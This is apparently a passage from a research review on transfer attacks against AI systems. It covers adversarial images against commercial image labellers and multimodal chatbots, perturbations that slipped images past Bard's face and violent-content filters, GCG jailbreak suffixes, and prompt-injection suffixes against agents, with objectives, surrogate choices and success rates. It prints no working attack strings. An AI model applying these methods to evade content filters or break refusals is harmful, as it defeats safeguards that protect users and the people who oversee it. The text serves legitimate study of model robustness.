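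### Cloud services that label images

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Yuhao Mao and colleagues attacked the image-labelling services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba. They altered 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using 180 combinations of nine attacks and various surrogates. The surrogates were modest networks, trained or fine-tuned on about 500 images per class. The perturbation budget was a tenth of the brightness range, about 25 levels, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the noise was visible.

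Scoring was harder than in the laboratory because the services return several labels with confidence scores, and their vocabularies don't match ImageNet's. Mao and colleagues manually listed the acceptable labels for each class on each service and ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained, and as matched if the returned labels included the wrong label that the surrogate had given.

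| Service | Misclassified, average over attacks | Matched, average over attacks | Misclassified, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Alibaba's matched rate can exceed its misclassified rate because one answer may contain both the right label and the wrong one. The study warns against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on ten classes, hand-made lists and a different threshold for each pair of services.

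The random-noise results in the last column weaken the case for the transfer attacks. For each image, Mao and colleagues randomly moved every colour value up or down by the full budget, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate. This method uses no gradient, yet it beat the average attack on all four services. It also beat FGSM, which by the study's own regression misled Google on roughly 30% of images. The result supports their finding that the L2 norm of the change matters most, as they say. But it also means that much of the success in these tests came from ordinary sensitivity to heavy noise, which doesn't require a weakness shared with the surrogate. Szegedy and colleagues had compared their transfer rates with noise in 2013. The momentum paper has no such comparison, though noise at its smaller budget would do less damage.

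Some laboratory findings survived. FGSM misled the services about seven points more often than a ten-step iterative attack did, which agrees with the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Others did not:

- Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates usually transfer better. On the object task, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well. VGG-16 beat both smaller and larger VGG networks by about eight points, but with one network of each size this may be a quirk of that VGG-16.
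- Earlier work had found VGG surrogates to be the best against networks of other designs. No architecture stood out on the commercial services.
- Pushing the surrogate's logit for the wrong label further above the others did not reliably help. The gap between probabilities predicted success better.

Pretraining gave the most puzzling result. Surrogates pretrained on ImageNet were about five points more accurate, but the adversarial images made with them misled the services 1.8 points less often. When shown these images, the services also gave the surrogate's wrong label 2 points more often. If greater accuracy made a surrogate more similar to the target, both rates should have risen.

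Mao and colleagues also conclude that targeted attacks transfer better in practice than Liu, Chen and colleagues had found in 2016, because the matched rates were all above zero. This is weak evidence, since some matches will happen by accident with ten classes and several labels per answer, and the study does not report the matched rate for unaltered images.

The choice of target service explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification between settings, and the choice of attack explained another 24%. The surrogate's pretraining and training data together explained about 1%. None of the nine attacks used momentum, so the study doesn't test the Tsinghua method.

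### Google's Bard and other chatbots in 2023

Chatbots that accept pictures became a new kind of target. These systems usually pass the picture through an image encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a language model uses to write its answer.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tried two attacks on Bard, which Google has since replaced with Gemini. The first pushes the altered image's embedding away from the original's on $N$ public encoders $f_i$ at once:

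$$\max_x \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|f_i(x) - f_i(x_{nat})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{nat}\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The three encoders were a ViT, CLIP and the one inside BLIP-2, an open model that describes images. The second attack used three complete multimodal models and pushed them towards writing a chosen sentence. Both attacks ran a version of the group's common weakness attack for 500 steps with a perturbation budget of 16, on 100 images from the 2017 contest set.

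Between 10 and 15 September 2023, the researchers asked Bard to describe each image. They counted a success only when Bard got the main object wrong, so a wrong count or colour didn't qualify. The embedding attack succeeded on 22% of images and the sentence attack on 10%. The team then sent the images from the embedding attack to three other chatbots.

| Chatbot | Wrong on unaltered images | Wrong on adversarial images | Refused adversarial images |
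|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 4% | 86% | 0% |

Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four. With only 100 images, the gap between Bard's 22% error rate and Bing Chat's 26% could easily be due to chance, and the order depends on how one counts refusals. Bing Chat declined to describe many images because of the noise in them, which is a fairly good response to a tampered picture. It was wrong on 37% of the images it did describe.

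A small test with 20 images suggests that the attack needed several encoders. Attacks using one encoder fooled Bard on zero or one image, those using two fooled it on two or three, and the attack using all three fooled it on four. A difference of one image is too small to rank the encoders, but the increase with more encoders is consistent with results from ensembles since 2016.

The team also tested two filters that kept Bard from describing certain pictures. At the standard budget, the attack got 4% of one set of 100 face photographs past the face filter and 8% of another. Doubling the budget raised these rates to 7% and 38%. The filter for violent or pornographic images did worse, letting through 36 of 100 altered pictures. The team concluded that both filters were easy to evade, but its results for the face filter contradict this.

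### Adding more surrogates

Three encoders had done better than one, so part of the same group asked how far this goes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, made targeted attacks with $T$ surrogates, where $T$ ran from 1 to 64. (This is Chuan Liu, not the Liu of the 2016 ImageNet paper.) The surrogates were public ImageNet classifiers of many designs, the budget was 8, and the targets were seven classifiers of families that the surrogates didn't include. The success rate fitted a straight line against the logarithm of $T$:

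$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Each doubling of $T$ therefore adds the same number of points. The paper reports a gain of more than 30 points on ordinary classifiers over the six doublings from $T = 1$ to $T = 64$, so each doubling added about five points. Defended models also showed gains, including more than 70 points on TSAIL's 2017 denoiser.

The formula can only hold over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%. Non-targeted attacks reached that ceiling so quickly that the researchers had to cut the budget to 2 to see the linear trend. A straight line against $\log T$ means that the target's loss improves slowly, by the same amount each time the number of surrogates doubles, although the paper describes the loss as falling exponentially.

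Their theorem instead implies that the gap between the attack's average loss on the target population and the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, so early surrogates matter far more than later ones. It assumes the surrogates are a random sample from the same population as the targets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that public ImageNet models are not such a sample and offer the theorem as motivation. The proof also sets the gradient to zero at the best image, which ignores the perturbation budget.

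MI-FGSM gained less from additional surrogates than methods that reconcile the surrogates' gradients. As the number of surrogates rose towards 30, its averaged gradient shrank almost to zero, because the surrogates' gradients pointed in unrelated directions and cancelled. The researchers say this stops the attack entirely, but they also report that its success kept rising as surrogates were added. The small gradient can't be the direct cause of the weaker gains, since MI-FGSM rescales each gradient anyway. The direction left after cancelling is probably less useful. Wang and colleagues had found that plain averaging beat the common weakness attack with four surrogates, so reconciling gradients may be better only with larger groups.

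For commercial chatbots, the team replaced the classifiers with 12 public CLIP-type encoders and moved the altered image's embedding towards that of a target picture. The table gives the share of images for which the chatbot's description mentioned the target object. The first two columns average the paper's rates for cat, car, ship, deer and bird targets.

| Chatbot | Budget 8, five targets | Budget 16, five targets | Budget 16, car only |
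|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 50% |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | 47% | 84% | 53% |
| Qwen-VL Plus (Alibaba) | 58% | 86% | 54% |

The abstract's claim of more than 90% success on GPT-4o holds when the target is a cat, ship or bird. The measure is also generous, because a description that mentions both the original dog and a faint cat counts as a success, as would any photograph that already showed a bird. Under a stricter measure, images also failed if their descriptions mentioned noise or poor quality, and the success rate was about ten points lower at a perturbation budget of 8.

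As the team added surrogates, the perturbations looked more and more like the target object, and at a very large perturbation budget they showed recognisable fur, antlers and feathers. A chatbot that reports a cat in such an image is partly right. The high success with many surrogates may come less from hidden fragility than from a faint picture of a cat that any good vision system would detect, as with the "jigsaw puzzle" attack of 2018.

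### Newer models

Every chatbot in those two studies has a successor. Newer attacks still work on current systems and keep the same basic approach of matching a target picture's features, though their success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no harder to fool.

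The most recent figures come from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026). On 1,000 pairs of source and target images, its attack averaged 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier attack. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the new attack reached 55.7% and the best earlier one 25.0%. The gains were much smaller on Claude Opus 5 (7.3 points) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.9 points).

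*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports much lower success rates than these in one analysis. The paper scores how similar the chatbot's description of the altered image is to that of the target image, and this analysis counts only scores of at least 0.9 as successes. The paper's own attack succeeded on 3.8% of images with GPT-5.4, 12.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. The rates for FOA-Attack, a method from 2025, were 0.6%, 4.1% and 1.3%. Letting the models reason before answering didn't help them, as the new attack then succeeded on 3.3%, 15.0% and 4.6% of images.

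The two papers may disagree less than their headline rates suggest. The October attack's average similarity was 0.542. If two thirds of its images had scored 0.9 or more, the average would have been at least 0.6, so its threshold for success must have been lower than 0.9. The frequency-domain attack had a higher average similarity on Claude Opus 4.6, 0.61, but a success rate of only 12.1%. If the papers score similarity in the same way, altered images typically move the description much of the way toward the target but rarely all the way.

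The developers of each attack ran these tests themselves, and I-FGSM's history in the classifier benchmarks is a reason for caution about the margins over older methods. Two further papers make other claims but add no success rates relevant to this comparison. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered image of a panda as a dog when used through their ordinary browser pages, so the attack survived whatever processing those products apply, at least in the chosen examples. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) claims to be the first study of universal targeted attacks on closed models, in which one perturbation must work on many images.

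### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Getting a chatbot to misdescribe a picture is different from getting it to obey a harmful request. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) looked for a single image that would make many models answer requests they should refuse. Despite a large effort, it found no broad transfer, even when attacking several models at once. Images transferred partly between models that started from identical weights and then had more training or more data. They didn't transfer between models whose image encoder was joined to the language model in one stage and models that used a two-stage procedure.

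This contrasts with the success of ensembles in the image-description studies, and the most likely reason is what the attacker has to control. A wrong description requires only a wrong embedding, while a jailbreak has to steer the language model through that embedding, and language models differ from one another more than encoders do. Dong and colleagues offered the same reason for their embedding attack beating their sentence attack. (Their comparison is not clean, since the sentence attack aimed at one particular output and the embedding attack only had to move away from the truth.)

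The failure may also reflect the methods available in 2024. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports image jailbreaks that do transfer. It attributes the earlier failures to a spiky loss surface that made images overfit the surrogate, and it smooths that surface by restricting the image and changing the loss. The momentum paper likewise attributed I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting. The 2026 result weakens any claim that vision-language models are inherently resistant to transferred jailbreaks.

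### How unseen these targets are

Attackers in the 2017 contest did well partly because their surrogates included the public networks that defenders relied on. Something similar may be happening with chatbots. Many open multimodal models process images with a public encoder such as CLIP, which an attacker can use as a surrogate. A high success rate against such a model is then close to a white-box result.

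Most commercial developers don't disclose their encoders, so for their products this is only a conjecture. The scaling study offers some circumstantial support, since its 12 surrogates included OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP, and both companies' chatbots were among the targets. But Anthropic has published no encoder, and its Claude 3.5 Sonnet still mentioned the target object 73% of the time at a budget of 16. Gemini was also not unusually easy to fool. Reuse of published weights therefore can't easily explain the whole pattern.

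A looser form of the explanation fits better. Encoders trained on very large collections of captioned web images may learn similar features even when they share no weights, and most of the 12 surrogates were trained on such collections, seven of them on LAION-2B. The CLIP results of Springer and colleagues and the detector experiment by Mamede and colleagues both suggest that the kind of training matters, and a CLIP-type surrogate probably had the same kind of training as a commercial encoder.

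Researchers could use open models to test whether the attacks transfer because of reused weights or because of the training method. They could run the same attack on multimodal models that differ only in their encoder: some with CLIP's weights, some with an encoder trained separately on other captioned images, and some with one trained without captions. A sharp drop in success for the second group would point to reused weights, and a drop only for the third would point to the training method. The published tests on commercial systems report one success rate per product, which is compatible with either explanation.

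## Whether attack suffixes transfer between language models

An attacker can also attempt a jailbreak with text alone, by adding a string of words and word fragments, called an attack suffix, to the end of a harmful request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish to a person. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the gradients of an open language model to search for a suffix, then sends it to a model whose weights are secret.

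### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Someone attacking an image model can change a pixel by one brightness level and expect the loss to change roughly as the gradient predicts. But replacing one token with another is always a large jump, so the attacker can use the gradient only to pick replacements that might help, and then has to run the model on them to find out which ones do.

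Suffix attacks also have no perturbation budget. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that any change to a text is visible, but that this hardly matters here, since no added words should make a model willing to give dangerous instructions. The attacker usually limits only the suffix's length, which was 20 tokens in the paper's experiments. Image results were harder to interpret because some of the success came from changes large enough to damage the picture. Suffixes avoid this difficulty because a damaged prompt doesn't help the attacker. When Zou and colleagues used very long suffixes on GPT-4, it more often failed to understand the request and asked for clarification, which counted as a failed attack.

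The attacker's goal is different too, since a suffix has to produce an answer that complies with the request. Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that makes an agreeing first sentence likely, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{agreeing opening} \mid \text{request and suffix})$$

They expect that once a model has begun by agreeing, it will go on to answer. This resembles a targeted attack on an image classifier but is easier in one respect, because many different answers count as compliance.

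### The 2023 attack and its transfer rates

The search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, measures the exact loss for a sample of them and keeps the best. To make one suffix work widely, Zou and colleagues summed the losses over 25 requests and two or four open models. They also scaled each gradient to length 1 before adding it, much as MI-FGSM normalises its gradients.

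This is an ensemble attack because it sums losses over several models, but the surrogates were closely related. They were two sizes of Vicuna and, in some runs, two sizes of Guanaco. Vicuna and Guanaco are both fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA model.

The table gives success rates on 388 harmful requests that played no part in the search. The companies' models are now several generations old.

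| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request that also asks for an agreeing opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
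| Success with at least one of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's best-known claims come from the last row, which allows the attacker up to four tries per request. For Google's PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for both GPT models, but a later passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

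Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the attack success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. Each of these results depends on only one or two suffixes, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The attack also overfitted, as the momentum paper had described for images. In the run on four surrogates, success on the closed models rose for the first half of the 500 steps and then fell, although the surrogates' loss kept declining slightly.

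### Whether shared training data explains the early results

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suspected that this explained their high success rate on GPT-3.5, since image attacks transfer unusually well between a network and a copy trained on its outputs. They proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on those models would also succeed more often.

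Their table gives this idea only mixed support. Suffixes made on Vicuna alone did no better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, and they did almost as well on PaLM 2, although the eight tries on PaLM 2 helped. In another test, LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs produced suffixes that transferred better than those from other surrogates. That result averages several closed models, so it doesn't show whether imitating Claude helps against Claude.

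### Re-tests on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They used the three combinations of surrogates that had worked best in 2023 and made three suffixes with each. They classified the answers with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, instead of searching for refusal phrases. They reported how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful answers compared with using no suffix.

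The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, and not to others. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three by preference optimisation, which adjusts a model according to judgements about which of its answers are better. Suffixes made on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model didn't transfer to the other.

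Part of this failure arose because some suffixes had little or no effect even on the models used to make them. Suffixes made on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 points on average, and two of the three made jointly on both Llama-2 models had no effect on either. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours. A suffix that fails on the model used to make it can't show whether that model shares a weakness with another, so these results are better evidence that GCG is unreliable than that the Llama-2 models share no weaknesses. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer consistently.

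Their most informative comparison was between ways of teaching a model to refuse. They fine-tuned a base Llama-2 model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of the requests in five safety tests, almost the same rate as the original, but GCG broke its refusals within a few steps. Other models that had learned to refuse from example answers were also easy to attack, and suffixes optimized on different models transferred to several of them. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is therefore weak evidence that a model resists suffixes.

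Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result, because a company may have patched its model or placed filters around it without saying so.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Suffixes mostly fail on newer closed models. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), transferred GCG suffixes succeeded 31.33% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5. Every other earlier method tested also scored zero on GPT-5, so the failure isn't specific to suffixes. The paper's own attack, which works differently, reached 18.67%.

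*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied a related threat, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The researchers made suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested them on seven other models. They used only 20 task pairs, and the attack had succeeded on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time for each one.

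| Model | Suffix made for one task | Suffix made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The suffix made for many tasks did worse on the surrogate but better on its larger relative. Similarly, images made to fool several networks do slightly worse on each surrogate but transfer better. The paper suggests that Gemini may share more structure with Qwen than the other closed models do, but with 20 task pairs, 7.7% is weak evidence for that.

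The newest targets in these two tests date from 2025. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) covers a later generation, but it trained a language model to write prompt injections instead of searching for suffixes. The attacker was trained against GPT-5.6 Terra, where it eventually succeeded on 45.0% of tasks within ten attempts. With no further training, it succeeded against the more robust GPT-5.6 Sol 2.9% of the time in one attempt and 7.3% within ten. The paper calls this a weak attack, but the result shows that success rates can fall sharply even when an attack is transferred between two models that one company released under the same name.

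Closed models may share weaknesses with open ones even if attack suffixes rarely work on the products built on them. Zou and colleagues gave their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and developers have since had years to train against such suffixes or block them before they reach the model. Gibberish is also easy to detect. In a 2024 test on Vicuna, a simple filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability cut GCG's success rate from 72.7% to 28.0%.

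### Momentum in the suffix search

That filter test comes from *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024), which brought the Tsinghua method to language models. Zhang and Wei credit the momentum paper for the idea. Dong and colleagues had also named stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model on a few training examples at a time, as a training technique that attackers might borrow. Zhang and Wei treat the suffix search as a version of that procedure, with harmful requests in place of training examples.

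At each step, they replace the current gradient with a running average, in which the old average has weight $\mu$ and the new gradient has weight $1-\mu$. They then use this average to shortlist replacement tokens. The remaining steps are the same as in GCG, so momentum affects which tokens are shortlisted but not how one is chosen from the shortlist.

They tested two open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 100 harmful requests, using 20 steps instead of the usual 500. The table gives their results for $\mu = 0.6$, the setting they recommend. In the transfer row, each model is attacked with suffixes from the other.

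| Measure | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, momentum | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suffix per request, success | 75.0% | 76.0% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| One suffix per request, steps needed | 12.62 | 12.55 | 5.88 | 5.77 |
| One suffix for many requests, average success | 38.1% | 48.6% | 58.7% | 61.9% |
| One suffix for many requests, best success during the run | 72.7% | 86.1% | 80.3% | 82.5% |
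| Transfer | 11.3% | 12.3% | 46.0% | 51.3% |

Momentum barely sped up the attack when each request had its own suffix, cutting the number of steps by less than 1% on Vicuna and 2% on Mistral, although the paper emphasizes acceleration. The gains were larger when one suffix was used for many requests, especially on Vicuna. But the Vicuna results varied so much across the five runs that the 10-point gain in average success is only about 1.4 standard errors.

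The larger gains may also depend on the baseline. At each step, Zou and colleagues add up the gradients of all the requests currently in use, while Zhang and Wei's procedure uses one request at a time. If Zhang and Wei's GCG baseline also uses one at a time, momentum partly restores the averaging that the original method already had. They acknowledge that they didn't try larger groups of requests.

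Momentum had a small measured effect on transfer. Mistral complied with 42.5% of the requests without any attack, and the suffixes raised this by 3.5 points without momentum and 8.8 points with it. Vicuna complied with 3.0% without an attack, and its results with and without momentum differed by one point. In the Tsinghua tests on image classifiers, momentum often doubled the transfer rate.

Old gradients are probably less useful in a suffix search than in an image attack. An image barely changes in one small step, so the previous gradient still roughly applies, but after a token swap the older gradients belong to a different suffix. Momentum also helped image attacks mainly by keeping extra steps from hurting transfer, and a search that stops after 20 steps may never reach the point where extra steps hurt it. A run of 500 steps, where Zou and colleagues saw transfer decline, would be a better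 test of whether momentum prevents overfitting in text.

### Links to the Tsinghua group

Zhang and Wei worked at Peking University, so their paper shows that the Tsinghua idea spread, but not that the Tsinghua group moved into suffix attacks. Their reference list does include a later connection to the group, a 2025 paper on the worst-case robustness of language models that Wei wrote with Huanran Chen, Dong, Su and Zhu. They also cite, as concurrent work, a 2024 paper by Xiaojun Jia and others on improving the suffix search. Its co-authors include Tianyu Pang and Chao Du, both former members of the group.

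### How far a suffix moves a model away from refusal

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposed that a gibberish string works because the model represents it much like meaningful text that resembles the output the attacker wants. It left transfer between models as an open problem. Later work has measured what suffixes do inside models.

Earlier researchers had found that many language models have a refusal direction, computed by taking the model's average internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) on harmful requests and subtracting its average activations on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

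Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether this direction predicts transfer. For a request with activations $a$, which become $a'$ once the suffix is added, they define the suffix push as

$$\Delta = \langle a, v\rangle - \langle a', v\rangle$$

where $v$ is the refusal direction. A large push means that the suffix has moved the request a long way from refusal. They also measured how far the suffix moved the activations at right angles to $v$, and how strongly the request alone pointed along it.

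They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open models and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 trials per model. The push strongly predicted success on all four. With the other measures at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other models. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained almost nothing about whether a suffix transferred.

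This is solid evidence about transfer between requests within the same model, but the evidence on transfer between models is thinner. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen 2.5 better than the reverse. The push predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but so few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama that no measure significantly predicted success.

The correlation also explains less than it seems to, because the refusal direction is by construction the one along which refusal varies. A suffix that stops a model from refusing will usually reduce its activations along that direction, whatever else it does. To test for a causal effect, Ball and colleagues modified the GCG search on Llama 3.2 to reward a larger push away from refusal. Success on a set of 40,000 pairs of requests and suffixes rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below the starting rate at the strongest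 ones. Rewarding the push therefore seems to help an attacker only slightly.

### Similar representations

A prompt that exploits one model's representations might also work on another model that represents text in similar ways. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The 10,329 attack prompts came from 33 kinds of jailbreak, so the main results aren't specific to suffixes.

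To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that that model represented most similarly. Two models are similar if their lists of neighbours overlap. This measure works even when the models' representations differ in size, and it doesn't depend on how the models handle harmful requests.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs, they then checked how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model. Prediction was good for every highly similar pair but for only some of the less similar pairs, so high similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

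They also changed the similarity directly, by training a source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the source model's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The largest change was between a Qwen and a Gemma model, whose overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs of models they tried, attacks on the trained copy, including those that used GCG suffixes, transferred better to the target than attacks on the original source model.

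This comes close to the experiment Zou and colleagues proposed, though with open models as targets. It's the best evidence that imitating a model's outputs makes an attacker's surrogate more useful, even if the outputs have nothing to do with safety. Two details weaken the case that similarity is the cause. The overlap rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer. They also compared each copy with the same model before the extra training. A copy trained for as long on a third model's answers would show whether the gain comes from imitating the target or from any further training.

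*One Leak Away* (2025) found that a pretrained model's representations could predict, with accuracy of around 75% or more, which jailbreak prompts would transfer to a model fine-tuned from it. The predictor also worked on fine-tuned models that had not been used to build it. An attacker who has the open model behind a private one therefore has a useful surrogate.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

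Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tried to explain why text suffixes sometimes transfer when image jailbreaks had not. They argue that an attack can transfer if it changes the input that models share, but an attack that changes a model's internal representation can transfer only if the models' representations line up.

The proof uses two networks that compute the same function. The first represents the input as $\phi(x)$ and outputs $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix that cancels out in the output. Any change to $x$ therefore affects both outputs equally, but adding the same change $\delta$ to both representations changes the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$.

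If $Q$ is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network is as likely to lower the second's output as to raise it. The typical size of its effect on the second is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times its effect on the first, where $H$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%.

The proof shows that two models can behave identically without sharing weaknesses in their representations. It assumes that both models give the same answer to every input, which makes transfer certain, so it can't show that suffixes should transfer between real models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation.

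Their experiments on language models used soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker inserts directly into a model in place of tokens. Soft prompts made on one model almost never worked on independently developed models with representations of the same size. They often worked on 13 versions of one Llama 3 model with different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning. The average cosine between the representations of any two of those versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. (The soft prompts themselves were unstable, and their success varied greatly with the random seed.)

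Gupta and colleagues then made text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others from the same collection. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and there was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models that shared a language model. Earlier researchers had found that image jailbreaks didn't transfer within this collection. Gupta and colleagues explain this by arguing that an image acts like a change to the model's internal representation, because each system has its own trained component for converting images into a form the language model can use.

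The distinction is useful for soft prompts but less clear for images. All the models receive the picture as input, so calling it a representation attack depends on treating the language model as the real system and the image encoder as outside it. The 2026 work that found transferable image jailbreaks also suggests that earlier ones failed to transfer partly because of the attack method.

### How far the image results carry over

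Demontis and colleagues identified two main factors in transfer, the target's fragility and the surrogate's alignment with the target, and both fit the text results quite well. In text, fragility seems to account for the sharp difference between models trained by preference optimisation and those that learned refusals from examples. Similarity between the models' representations plays the role of alignment, and in both fields the best surrogates are models related to the target. The lesson about overfitting also holds, since suffixes transferred worse when they came from long searches or were made for a single task.

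There is less evidence that attacking several surrogates improves transfer for language models than for image classifiers. The gains for image classifiers depended on combining networks of different designs, which is harder with language models because many split text into tokens differently. GCG can add up gradients directly only when the models share a vocabulary, so Meade and colleagues couldn't combine Gemma or Starling with Llama-2. An ensemble of four LLaMA descendants is closer to an image ensemble made up entirely of ResNets, and it provides little evidence of what a varied ensemble could do.

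Image and text attacks differ most in how well they transfer to current commercial models. Altered images still change what chatbots report seeing, while transferred suffixes rarely get a recent closed model to comply. This comparison is uneven because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and test for this before release, but have little reason to train against misdescribing pictures, which is usually harmless. A comparison on open models, with no filters and no training against published suffixes, would be fairer to the text attacks. On those models, suffix results range from no transfer to nearly complete transfer.
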